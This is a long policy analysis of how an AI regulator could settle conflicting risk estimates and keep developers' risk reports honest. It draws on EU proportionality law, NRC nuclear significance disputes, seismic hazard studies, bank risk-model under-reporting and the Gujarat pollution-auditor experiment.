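European Union law requires regulators' demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for tests of AI models. A test must be suitable, meaning it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome test would be as effective. It must also be balanced, meaning its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusions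 such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

One proposal is to start with cheap tests and move to demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Its example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in public software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three existing tests, directs the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. A regulator could then require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and seems to cost the most.

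Mougan and colleagues say there is no settled way yet to weigh a test's information against its burden. Calculating the value of information is one way to do it, at least for a single decision. Suppose a cheap screening test sets tasks that require dangerous ability, and half of safe models fail them but only 1% of dangerous models do. This test has the same error rates as the last test in the first table, so it is worth $435 million. If a model succeeds at the tasks, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 66%. A demanding second test that is right 90% of the time would then be worth only about $42 million, compared with $455 million if the regulator had used it first. The second test would still be proportionate if it cost $5 million, but not if it cost $50 million.

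This calculation is only as accurate as its error rates, which evaluators rarely know. Mougan and colleagues also stress that EU law includes a precautionary principle, which adds considerable weight to the case for testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. A regulator should therefore not treat proportionality as a reason to stop at the cheapest test.

### When doubt means delay, and when it means release

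A developer's willingness to provide evidence depends on what happens to its model if it provides none. Suppose the developer would earn $200 million from a year of sales and believes its own risk estimate, so it expects a 90% chance of passing the regulator's test. If the regulator keeps the model off the market while the risk is in doubt, the test is worth up to $180 million to the developer. Its best response is to run the test quickly, stop as soon as it reaches the standard, and press the regulator for an easier test. It will abandon a model whose likely profits don't cover the cost of testing.

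If the model is already on sale and stays on sale while doubt remains, the same test can only hurt the developer, which has a 10% chance of losing $200 million in sales and must also pay for the test. Its best response is to promise a study, argue about the method and finish as late as possible. A developer that privately thought its model dangerous would expect to lose $180 million, so it would have an even stronger reason to avoid testing.

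Restricting a product when its risk is uncertain does not guarantee that the developer will investigate. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a company divides its resources between developing a product and looking for harms. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, the company doesn't look, because finding a harm would only bring a fine. If the regulator bans such products, the company has a reason to find out how harmful its product is, but only if the fine for a known harm leaves it some profit.

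Their model covers products that companies can't easily change after discovering a harm. AI developers often can change their products. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier before the retest of Fable 5's safeguards. A developer's reward for finding a fault can therefore be the chance to fix it and then release the AI model.

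## How do nuclear regulators settle conflicting risk numbers?

AI developers and regulators rarely publish risk figures that can be compared, but in nuclear safety such figures have conflicted for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the companies that run nuclear plants use separate risk models of the same reactors. When the models give different estimates of how serious a mistake was, the NRC follows a written procedure to decide which estimate to act on.

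### From an inspection finding to a colour

The procedure covers mistakes at licensed plants. Inspectors look for a "performance deficiency", such as a badly written maintenance procedure, and analysts estimate how much it added to the plant's normal risk. NRC's current manual, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), measures this mainly as the added yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and sorts findings into four colours.

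| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1 million | very low |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | low |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | moderate |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | high |

A parallel scale for large early releases of radioactivity has cut-offs ten times lower. The result also depends on how long the fault lasted. If a broken pump raises the risk of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year but stays broken for a tenth of a year, it adds 1 in 100,000, which is on the line between White and Yellow.

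An inspector makes the first assessment. If the finding doesn't look Green, a review board usually meets to agree on what went wrong and how to analyse it. Risk analysts then estimate the added risk, often with NRC's own computer model of the plant, and a panel of managers sets a preliminary colour. If the colour is White or worse, the operator can contest it at a public conference or in writing. The panel considers the reply, and NRC sends its final decision by letter. NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

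Several rules help prevent long disputes. The NRC expects both sides to use the "best available information", meaning information ready to use at the time. If the operator can't supply enough of it within a reasonable period, the panel decides without it. Inspectors can also drop a question about what the rules require if answering it would take a lot of work and the issue would matter very little even if they were right.

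The operator can appeal a final White, Yellow or Red finding, but only on grounds NRC listed in advance. In its appeal procedure, NRC (2024) warns staff not to let an appeal become a drawn-out review.

The colour helps determine how closely NRC supervises the plant. Even a Red finding doesn't necessarily mean the plant is unsafe to run, because enough safety margin may remain. NRC finishes many cases fairly quickly once it has a preliminary colour. For example, NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station* (2026) confirmed a White finding on a diesel generator about seven weeks after the preliminary letter.

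### The dropped stator at Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant run by Entergy, were moving a 525-ton stator, the stationary part of a generator, when their temporary hoist collapsed. One person died and eight were injured. Unit 1 was already shut down for refuelling. The falling stator cut it off from outside power for six days, pulled out the cables of a backup diesel generator and broke a water main, which flooded parts of the plant. Unit 1's two emergency diesel generators started and kept the fuel cool. Unit 2 shut down and lost some of its outside power.

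*Arkansas Nuclear One* (NRC, 2014) gives the NRC's preliminary findings and the calculations behind them. Entergy had not properly checked the hoist's design or tested it under load. The core was undamaged, so analysts calculated the chance that the accident would have led to core damage and compared it with the usual cut-offs. For Unit 1 the chance was 3.8 in 10,000, which is rated Red. About 97% of this risk came from one scenario, in which the emergency diesels fail, nobody restores power, and the water covering the fuel boils away over about four days.

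Entergy's figure was 4.8 in a million, which rates as White and is about 80 times lower than the NRC's. Entergy argued that staff could have restored outside power in any of three ways, with a 97% chance of success, or run a pump on temporary power to add water. The NRC's final letter, *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014), answers each argument.

| NRC's estimate for Unit 1 | Chance of core damage | Colour |
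|---|---|---|
| Preliminary figure | 3.8 in 10,000 | Red |
| Fuel stays covered for 115 hours, not 96 | 2.6 in 10,000 | Red |
| Staff also have a 90% chance of restoring outside power | 6 in 100,000 | Yellow |
| Pump on temporary power (no extra credit) | 6 in 100,000 | Yellow |

The extra 19 hours mattered more than the second row shows. Entergy pointed out that its staff had made a temporary connection to outside power about 106 hours (4.4 days) after the accident. That would have been too late if the fuel was uncovered after 96 hours, but in time if it stayed covered for 115 hours.

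The NRC chose 90% instead of 97% because in a real blackout, fewer people would have been available to build the connections, and they would have been working without a procedure, under more stress and in worse conditions. It gave no extra credit for the pump because the pump also needed temporary cables from an outside supply.

The 90% figure was a judgement, and the finding's colour depended on it. NRC had acknowledged in its preliminary report that no existing method of estimating human error was designed for improvised repairs like these. The method it tried gave a chance of failure between 10% and 50%. The final letter used 10%, the most favourable value for Entergy. At 50%, the finding would probably have stayed Red.

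Using Entergy's 97% would not have made the finding White, because a separate scenario in the preliminary analysis was enough for Yellow by itself. That scenario, in which operators fail to restore cooling, had a probability of 1.6 in 100,000. So the two models probably differed in other ways that the final letter doesn't explain.

For Unit 2, NRC's figure was 2.8 in 100,000 and Entergy's was 0.18 in 100,000. The main dispute was about the backup diesel generator with the damaged connections. Entergy argued that Unit 2's operators would have used it because they didn't know about the damage. NRC replied that Unit 1's operators did know, and that the procedure for starting the generator required the two crews to talk. Unit 2's crew would then have stopped to investigate, which would have taken too long in the fastest accidents. NRC therefore counted the generator as usable only in slower accidents,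 which lowered its figure to 1.2 in 100,000. The finding stayed Yellow, although a further reduction of a sixth would have brought it down to White.

NRC thus acted on its own figure, but only after Entergy's evidence had led it to cut that figure for Unit 1 to less than a sixth of the original. The arithmetic mean of the two original figures would have been Red, and the geometric mean Yellow. NRC could not have learned from either mean that the colour depended on how long the water would last and how well people could improvise.

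Entergy also knew before the conference what evidence might help. In its preliminary letter, NRC wrote that some credit for emergency equipment might be justified, and asked about procedures, training and whether the equipment was already in place. Anthropic received much less information than this in June 2026. NRC's final letter came three months after the preliminary one, but almost 15 months after the accident.

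The calculation was less reliable than its precise figures make it look. NRC had no model of Unit 1 for shutdown periods, so it adapted the one for normal operation. It also did not analyse the uncertainty in the result. These weaknesses are tolerable when a regulator uses the result to decide how much extra supervision a plant gets, but they would be much harder to defend if it used the result to decide whether a product could be sold.

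### Two earthquake studies of the same plants

An earlier dispute concerned earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised NRC to reconsider the chance of a large earthquake along the eastern seaboard, like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 plant sites, and recommended that the industry do its own study for comparison. A group of utilities funded a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of the sites. Both studies came out in 1989.

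Livermore and EPRI ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean estimates of the yearly chance of strong shaking were consistently higher, according to the National Research Council, a scientific body that later reviewed the dispute. At some sites the means differed by orders of magnitude. The medians were closer. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992) put the difference at a factor of about 1.2 in a standard for its own sites, although the Council showed two sites where Livermore's median was well above EPRI's. The means differed more because Livermore's ranges were wider and a few very high values can dominate an average, as with the linear pool.

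An early comparison by Livermore found that the studies reached different results because they had counted earthquakes from different minimum sizes, used different models of ground shaking, and treated local site conditions differently. The National Research Council observed that this comparison showed where the calculations diverged, but not why competent scientists with similar data had chosen such different inputs.

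### A badly framed question

Livermore eventually traced most of the gap to the way it had questioned its experts. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes happen in a region with the formula

log *N* = *a* − *b* × *m*,

where *N* is the expected number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude *m*. In the 1980s, Livermore sent its experts questionnaires asking for *a* and *b* and for the uncertainty in each. Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, NRC's 1994 report on the revised estimates, explains that this could produce unrealistically high rates of large earthquakes.

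Suppose an expert's best estimates are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, which implies an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more about once in 3,200 years. If *b* were 0.8 and *a* stayed the same, the rate would be 20 times as high. But the rate at magnitude 3.75 would also be almost six times as high, and records of small earthquakes might rule that out. If the expert keeps the original rate at magnitude 3.75, lowering *b* to 0.8 also lowers *a*, and the rate at magnitude 6.5 rises to only about 3.5 times its original value. An expert who states the uncertainty in *a* and *b* separately can easily imply rates they would reject if they saw them.

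In 1992 and 1993, Livermore interviewed the experts individually. It showed them the earthquake record beside the rates that their earlier answers implied. It then asked them directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes, with a range for each. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower. Livermore also held a workshop on ground shaking and asked for new estimates of it.

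Sobel reports that the revision cut the mean estimated chance of ground acceleration above 0.2 g (a fifth of gravity) by a factor of 5 to 30. The new earthquake rates accounted for a factor of about 5, and the new shaking estimates for a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. The Livermore and EPRI estimates then differed only by small factors, which the National Research Council considered satisfactory given the uncertainties.

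In this dispute, the study done for the regulator changed most. If the regulator had acted on the higher figure, it would have used a mean that its contractor later cut by a factor of at least five. Waiting for earthquakes to show which study was right would have taken far too long. Livermore found the problem by checking whether its experts believed what their answers implied.

### The SSHAC procedure

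In 1993 NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of those involved wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it decided to develop a better method for future ones. In its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that such studies disagreed mainly because of their procedures, not their earth science.

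The committee defined four levels of study, with more expert involvement at each. At the lower levels, a "technical integrator" reviews the evidence and the competing views. The highest level is for the most complex and disputed questions, and adds a panel of experts and someone to lead it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The experts share data and hear the case for each competing theory.
2. Each expert evaluates the full range of theories that the evidence could support, including ones they don't favour.
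3. Each expert advises the leader on how much weight the informed scientific community as a whole would give each theory.
4. The leader combines this advice into a single distribution that shows both the common ground and the disagreement.

Independent reviewers follow the work from the start, so that they can correct a bad procedure before it shapes the result. Budnitz and colleagues wanted the final distribution to show how far informed opinion varied, and did not expect the experts to agree on one correct theory. They thought that weighting the experts equally would usually be fair after enough discussion. If one expert's view remained far from the rest, the leader could give it less weight to keep it from driving the result.

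Giving an outlying estimate less weight protects the result from a badly mistaken expert, but also makes it less sensitive to a lone expert who has correctly seen a danger. Bengio and colleagues designed their AI guardrail to avoid the second problem. A regulator using the SSHAC method for catastrophes should therefore require the leader to publish any estimate that received less weight, the reasons, and what the result would have been with equal weights.

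NRC, DOE and EPRI later built one model of earthquake sources together. Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S.* reported that the model took four years and $7 million and replaced those from the late 1980s. NRC urged the owners of 62 plants to use it to reassess their hazards. A shared model removes one source of conflict, but if it is wrong, both sides will make the same mistake and have no second figure to help them notice it.

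### What could an AI regulator borrow?

Nuclear analysts have records of how often pumps and diesel generators fail, and a standard way to combine those failures into a probability of core damage. These kept the Arkansas dispute narrow but didn't settle it. NRC and Entergy agreed on much of the calculation and argued mainly about a few recovery actions that people might have taken in an emergency. A dispute about an AI model could involve almost every part of the calculation, including which routes to catastrophe to count.

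The four colour bands would also be too narrow for AI. Each of the middle two spans a factor of ten. If an assessor's 90% range extends a factor of 34 either side of 3 in 100,000, it reaches from Green to Red. An AI regulator would need fewer, wider bands, and would have to publish the uncertainty in its estimates, which NRC did not do for Arkansas.

Records of past failures would also be less reliable for AI, because attackers look for the weakest safeguard and change their methods, whereas a diesel generator doesn't become more likely to fail when someone publishes its failure rate. NRC publishes most of its procedure, but not the parts for judging cybersecurity and a plant's performance in mock attacks. An AI regulator assessing misuse would often have similar reasons to withhold details, so it could not be as open as NRC was about Arkansas.

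NRC has another method, based on qualitative criteria, for findings that its models can't easily estimate. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) explains the reasoning behind it. This method is the exception for nuclear plants but would probably be the norm for AI at first. An AI regulator would then need to define its verbal categories before it saw a developer's results, because otherwise officials could fit the category to the decision they wanted.

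The procedure is easier to copy, especially for faults found after release. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government could have published a preliminary estimate of *q*, the chance that the bypass defeated the safeguards completely. Using the invented risks given earlier for that dispute, a *q* of 50% would have put the model's risk at about 1 in 2,000, above the threshold. Anthropic could then have presented its comparison with other models. If that had persuaded officials to lower *q* to 5%, the risk would have fallen to about 1 in 17,000, and they would have lifted the restriction and given a public reason for the change.

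An AI regulator would need a much faster procedure, because NRC's 255-day target is about 70% of the one-year commercial life of the model in the worked case. It would also need to decide at the start whether the model could stay on the market, whereas Arkansas kept its existing licences while NRC worked out the colour of its finding.

Livermore's experience with its questionnaires is probably the most useful for AI, because regulators can learn from it without a record of AI catastrophes. An AI regulator should ask experts about things they can picture, such as how many serious attacks they expect in ten years and how many would get past the safeguards. It should then show them the yearly risk their answers imply and let them revise those answers. The developer's experts should do the same exercise, since a badly framed question can make an estimate too low as easily as too high.

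A full SSHAC study would take too long for a single AI model, but it could work for questions whose answers change slowly and affect every model, such as how many groups would attempt a catastrophic attack. Suppose such a study settled the chance of a serious attempt in the earlier example at 1 in 10 a year. The regulator's figure would still be 1 in 1,000, while the developer's would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The two figures would still be on opposite sides of the threshold, but the regulator and developer would disagree only about how often the safeguards fail, which evaluators can test in weeks.

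## Do developers understate risk when the figure decides the outcome?

If a developer's figure influences a regulator's decision, the developer has a reason to adjust it. It is hard to measure whether AI developers would do so, because most publish ratings in words and few decisions have depended on a number. Banks are the best-studied comparison. Regulators let many large banks use their own risk estimates to work out how much capital they must hold. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses, and it is expensive, so a low risk estimate saves the bank money.

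### What an unsupported figure can convey

Suppose a developer knows its model's yearly risk of catastrophe but offers no evidence the regulator can check. The risk is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The regulator's threshold is 1 in 5,000, so it wants to allow only the safest of these models. The developer keeps the profits and would pay for only part of the harm, so it also wants to release a model with a risk of 1 in 1,000. It would rather not release a model with a risk of 1 in 100, because a catastrophe that could ruin the company is too likely.

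The developer will then report 1 in 100,000 whether the truth is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the regulator learns only that the risk isn't 1 in 100. If those two risks are equally common, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the regulator should restrict every model reported this way. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" because they are free to make and nobody can verify them. They convey information only to the extent that both sides want the same decision. Developers with safe models suffer too, because the regulator can't tell their honest reports from false ones.

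### Two figures for the same borrower

Under older banking rules, a bank held the same capital against every ordinary corporate loan, however risky the borrower. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and required more capital when that estimate was higher. Like an AI developer's risk figure, the estimate is a regulated company's own assessment of how likely a bad outcome is.

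Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, drew on Germany's phased introduction of these rules. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new method, and supervisors approved those banks' models one group of loans at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore reported some default probabilities that determined its capital and others that did not yet affect it. Some companies had loans of both kinds from different banks, so those banks were estimating the same company's probability of default.

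For the same company in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22 to 29% lower when it affected the bank's required capital. At a typical probability, this cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. The low estimates also understated actual defaults. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The estimates that did not affect capital had no such bias. Banks also charged higher interest on the group of loans with the low estimates, which suggests that they knew how risky those loans were.

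Banks understated risk most when doing so saved them the most money, such as when they were short of capital. They also understated it more when the rules let them estimate more of the inputs themselves.

Behn and colleagues think that the reform changed banks' incentives and that the models then became worse at measuring risk. They do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. A bank's estimate for an existing borrower hardly changed when the loan moved to the new system, and the bias was worse in loans made after the reform. Supervisors had approved all of these models, and a bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. The German evidence is a strong argument against an AI regulator approving a developer's method once and then trusting the figures it produces.

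Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern among 15 very large banks that shared loans in the United States. When several banks own parts of one loan, each bank estimates the borrower's chance of default. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the middle estimate for the same loan, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in reported probabilities between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached as much as one percentage point, when the typical loan had a default probability of 0.7%.

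Plosser and Santos give good reasons to doubt that banks with little capital were simply more optimistic. The same bank reported lower risks when its capital was lower, and the effect was stronger for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, so these banks were probably leaving out things they knew. The study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so it doesn't show which bank was right.

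### When losses can check the figure

A bank's trading desk reports a "value at risk", a loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors can count how often the actual loss is larger. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted these days for 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. Losses should exceed an accurate figure about 0.63 times a quarter, and at these banks they did so 0.54 times on average.

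That average combines very different results for banks with plenty of capital and banks with little. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Riskier trading cannot explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a larger possible loss, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100.

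Bad models might explain it, particularly during the financial crisis, when breaches became much more common at every kind of bank. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of a step in the penalties. A fifth breach within a year brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks just past this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just short of it. A bank's models are unlikely to get suddenly worse at the fifth breach, but by then the bank has already incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose from another breach. A regulator that punishes understated AI risks should therefore increase the penalty with each offence.

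The timing of the penalty also matters. A bank that understates its risk saves capital now and is penalized later, if it is caught. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress and capital was hardest to raise. An AI developer racing to release a model before its rivals might also give little weight to a fine several years away.

### How much of this applies to AI?

If the developer in the worked case had lowered its figure by 29%, as some German banks did, its real estimate would be about 1 in 71,000, still far below the threshold of 1 in 5,000. A bias of this size could not explain a hundredfold disagreement, and it would change the decision only if the developer's estimate was close to the threshold.

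AI developers have much more room than banks to understate risk, because supervisors can compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults within a few years but can't check AI estimates in the same way. Both loan studies found more bias where banks had more discretion, so AI developers' estimates are probably more biased than banks', though nobody has measured this.

There is little direct evidence. METR criticised the support for two of Anthropic's ratings but accepted the ratings themselves, so its reviews do not show that Anthropic understated a risk. In the Arkansas nuclear case, Entergy's figure for Unit 1 was about 80 times lower than the NRC's. That fits the pattern in banking, but an operator has little reason to contest a finding unless its own figure is lower, so the operator's figure would usually be the lower one in published disputes even if most operators were honest.

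An AI regulator could get better evidence by copying Germany's gradual introduction. It could ask developers for a figure for every hazard from the start. Only the biological figures would affect approval in the first year, and the cyber figures would be added in the second. If the cyber figures for new models then fell while independent estimates stayed level, the developers would probably be responding to the rule.

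### Why a catastrophe cannot keep forecasts honest

If a trading desk understates its risk, its losses will usually exceed its figure too often within a year or two, but a developer that understates the risk of a catastrophe will probably never see one. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year but reports 1 in 100,000, which lets it earn $200 million from a year of sales. If only a catastrophe could reveal the understatement, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion to make it unprofitable. Few companies could pay that much, and a developer responsible for a $10 trillion catastrophe would probably be bankrupt already.

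Scoring the forecast works no better. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0. If the true probability is *p* and the developer reports *q*, reporting *q* instead of *p* raises the expected score by

(*p* − *q*)².

Even if the regulator charged the developer $1 billion times its Brier score (the squared error of its forecast), a developer that believed the risk was 1 in 1,000 would expect to lose only $980 by reporting 1 in 100,000. To keep developers honest, a regulator has to check their reports against events that happen more often than catastrophes.

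### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about how to make risk reports more honest comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

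- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- they sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the usual arrangement, 29% of auditors' readings falsely put a pollutant below the legal limit. For particulates, a major air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while independent engineers found that 59% did. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them. The existing safeguards failed to prevent this, even though an auditor could lose its licence for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in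 a row.

The four changes made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new one, so the improvement was not just due to better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed.

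Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, although the researchers did not randomise when they began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random would still skip the measurements if the fee was too low to pay for them, and if surprise checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again.

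### Could AI evaluators work the same way?

Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Johnson (2026) wrote in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory. Developers who choose their own evaluators may get the same kind of reports that Gujarat's factories did.

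The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from accepting any payment that depends on their findings. This would not be enough, because evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a motive to please the developer, as Gujarat's auditors did with the plants. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the forum's separate independence standard, arguing that it does not cover recent employment or pending job offers and cannot stop a developer from using future access to its models as leverage.

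Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes something closer to the Gujarat reform. A government agency would rate evaluators and could assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. An industry fund could pay the evaluators, and they might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. Random assignment would answer the objection about future access, because developers would no longer choose which evaluators return, and the waiting period would address the concern about job offers.

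Random assignment needs enough evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent AI evaluators does not yet exist. If only three could assess biological risks, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. Until there are more evaluators, the regulator could do some of the work itself. It also has to ask evaluators broad enough questions, because honest answers to narrow ones can reassure people without protecting them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

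Surprise checks are harder to use for AI than for pollution. The engineers in Gujarat could measure what came out of a chimney, but a second AI evaluator can only make another estimate. If the errors of honest assessors have a standard deviation of a factor of five, as assumed earlier, about a third of pairs of independent estimates will differ by more than a factor of ten, so a single large gap is poor evidence of dishonesty.

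A long record is much better evidence. If a developer's figures averaged a third of the second evaluator's over twenty independent comparisons, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The comparisons can cover parts of the risk, such as how often a filter fails, so the regulator needn't wait for twenty models. The evaluator should test the version customers use, without notice, so the developer can't prepare a special one. It should also make its estimate before seeing the developer's. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may report what they expect other banks to report, and AI assessors could do the same.

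### Penalties, whistleblowers and forecasts

A regulator can also punish developers for misleading it, whichever decision rule it follows. Plosser and Santos cite the economists Kaplow and Shavell for the principle that the expected punishment must exceed the cost of reporting honestly. If an honest figure would cost the developer $200 million in profits and the regulator has a 10% chance of catching a false one, the fine must exceed $2 billion. If better detection raises the chance to 50%, a more realistic fine of just over $400 million is enough.

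Anthropic's framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements, and penalise developers that misrepresent their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The German banks show the limits of such a rule. They lowered their figures through many defensible modelling choices, and a prosecutor might not have found one false statement. The rule would work better for facts that are clearly true or false. For example, developers could be required to certify that they disclosed every relevant test, tested the same model they plan to release, and did not leave out a higher estimate by any of their staff.

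Whistleblowers matter because an employee may be the only person who can expose a false certificate. Anthropic proposes anonymous reporting channels inside companies, a ban on retaliation, and a ban on contracts that stop employees from reporting to the authorities. Developers should also have to keep the risk estimates they use for other purposes, such as buying insurance or deciding how much to spend on security. The interest rates German banks charged suggested that the banks knew more about risk than they had told supervisors, and these records could reveal the same about AI developers.

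The regulator can also use forecasts it can check quickly, suggested earlier for setting weights, to catch a developer that understates risk. Suppose a developer correctly believes its safeguards miss 10% of attacks but reports 1%. Evaluators then make 100 independent attempts of the kind the forecast covers. If the regulator investigates whenever more than three get through, it will catch this developer 99% of the time. If the 1% figure is correct, the same rule will trigger an investigation only about 2% of the time.

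A developer that knows which forecasts the regulator will score can be honest about those and optimistic about everything else. For example, it could admit that its safeguards miss 10% of attacks, but cut its estimate of the number of serious attacks to a tenth, and so report the same total risk as if the safeguards missed only 1%. To prevent this, the regulator should supply the numbers that nobody can test, perhaps from a shared expert study like those used to estimate earthquake risk, and let the developer estimate the rest.

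In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that bank regulators should rely more on simple rules such as the leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital without using the bank's risk estimates. An AI regulator could similarly require certain safeguards for every model above a given level of ability, however low the developer's risk estimate. This rule would sometimes require safeguards that a safe model doesn't need, so it suits cheap safeguards better than long delays.

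### Could a developer overstate the risk?

Developers may also have reasons to overstate risk. A model that could help attack a power grid is presumably good at ordinary programming too, so a warning about it can also advertise its abilities. Alarm about AI in general might lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. In Germany, the high cost of using internal models kept smaller banks from adopting them, and the banks that did adopt them increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. However, those banks gained by understating risk, and there is little evidence about whether AI developers overstate it.

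A developer is unlikely to overstate the risk figure that decides whether it may release its own model. It has more to gain from exaggerating the dangers of a model without safeguards, a model it doesn't plan to sell, or a rival's model. It could even say that its model is extremely dangerous without safeguards, to advertise the model's abilities, and that its safeguards are nearly perfect, to get the model approved. An honest developer with a capable model and good safeguards would say the same, so the regulator still has to test the safeguards.

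Banks sometimes reported too much risk as well. From 2002 to 2006, the banks studied by Begley and colleagues had losses above their value-at-risk figures only 0.09 times a quarter, about a seventh of the expected rate. A regulator that had doubled every bank's figure to correct for understatement would have made the estimates for those years even less accurate. This is another reason to measure a developer's bias before correcting for it.

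## What if the regulator is wrong, and what can an appeal correct?

Developers have reasons to report low risk estimates, but the regulator's estimate can also be wrong, either too high or too low. Any rule that gives the regulator's estimate much weight needs a way to correct it, usually an appeal. Drug agencies provide the best evidence on regulators' errors and on appeals.

### Where a regulator's errors come from

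A regulator usually knows less about a model than its developer does. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways an AI regulator could decide on incomplete information. It might see only some of a laboratory's tests, approve a model without seeing a modified version, or see every test and still miss a danger that none of them measured. In banking, by contrast, US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, and regulators collect hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter.

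A regulator without enough staff may borrow a risk model from a developer, a contractor or another industry, along with the model's flaws. A badly framed questionnaire made the hazard look too high in the Livermore earthquake study. Carpenter and Ezell describe the opposite error: before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests of financial institutions made the risk look too low because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

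Politics can also push the figure either way. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may prefer a low figure, and one that is quarrelling with a developer may prefer a high one. Officials distrusted Anthropic before anyone reported the Fable 5 bypass, and outsiders can't tell whether they exaggerated its severity without seeing the government's evaluation. Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, usually lowers the figure. It can happen without corruption, for example if officials hope to work for a developer later or rely on developers to explain the technology.

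Fear of blame, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser thought made the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too cautious, depends on which errors people can see. Newspapers can name the people killed by an approved drug, but when a useful drug arrives two years late, people rarely know which of the patients who died waiting would have been saved. But people sometimes notice delay. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had more media coverage and a richer patient organisation.

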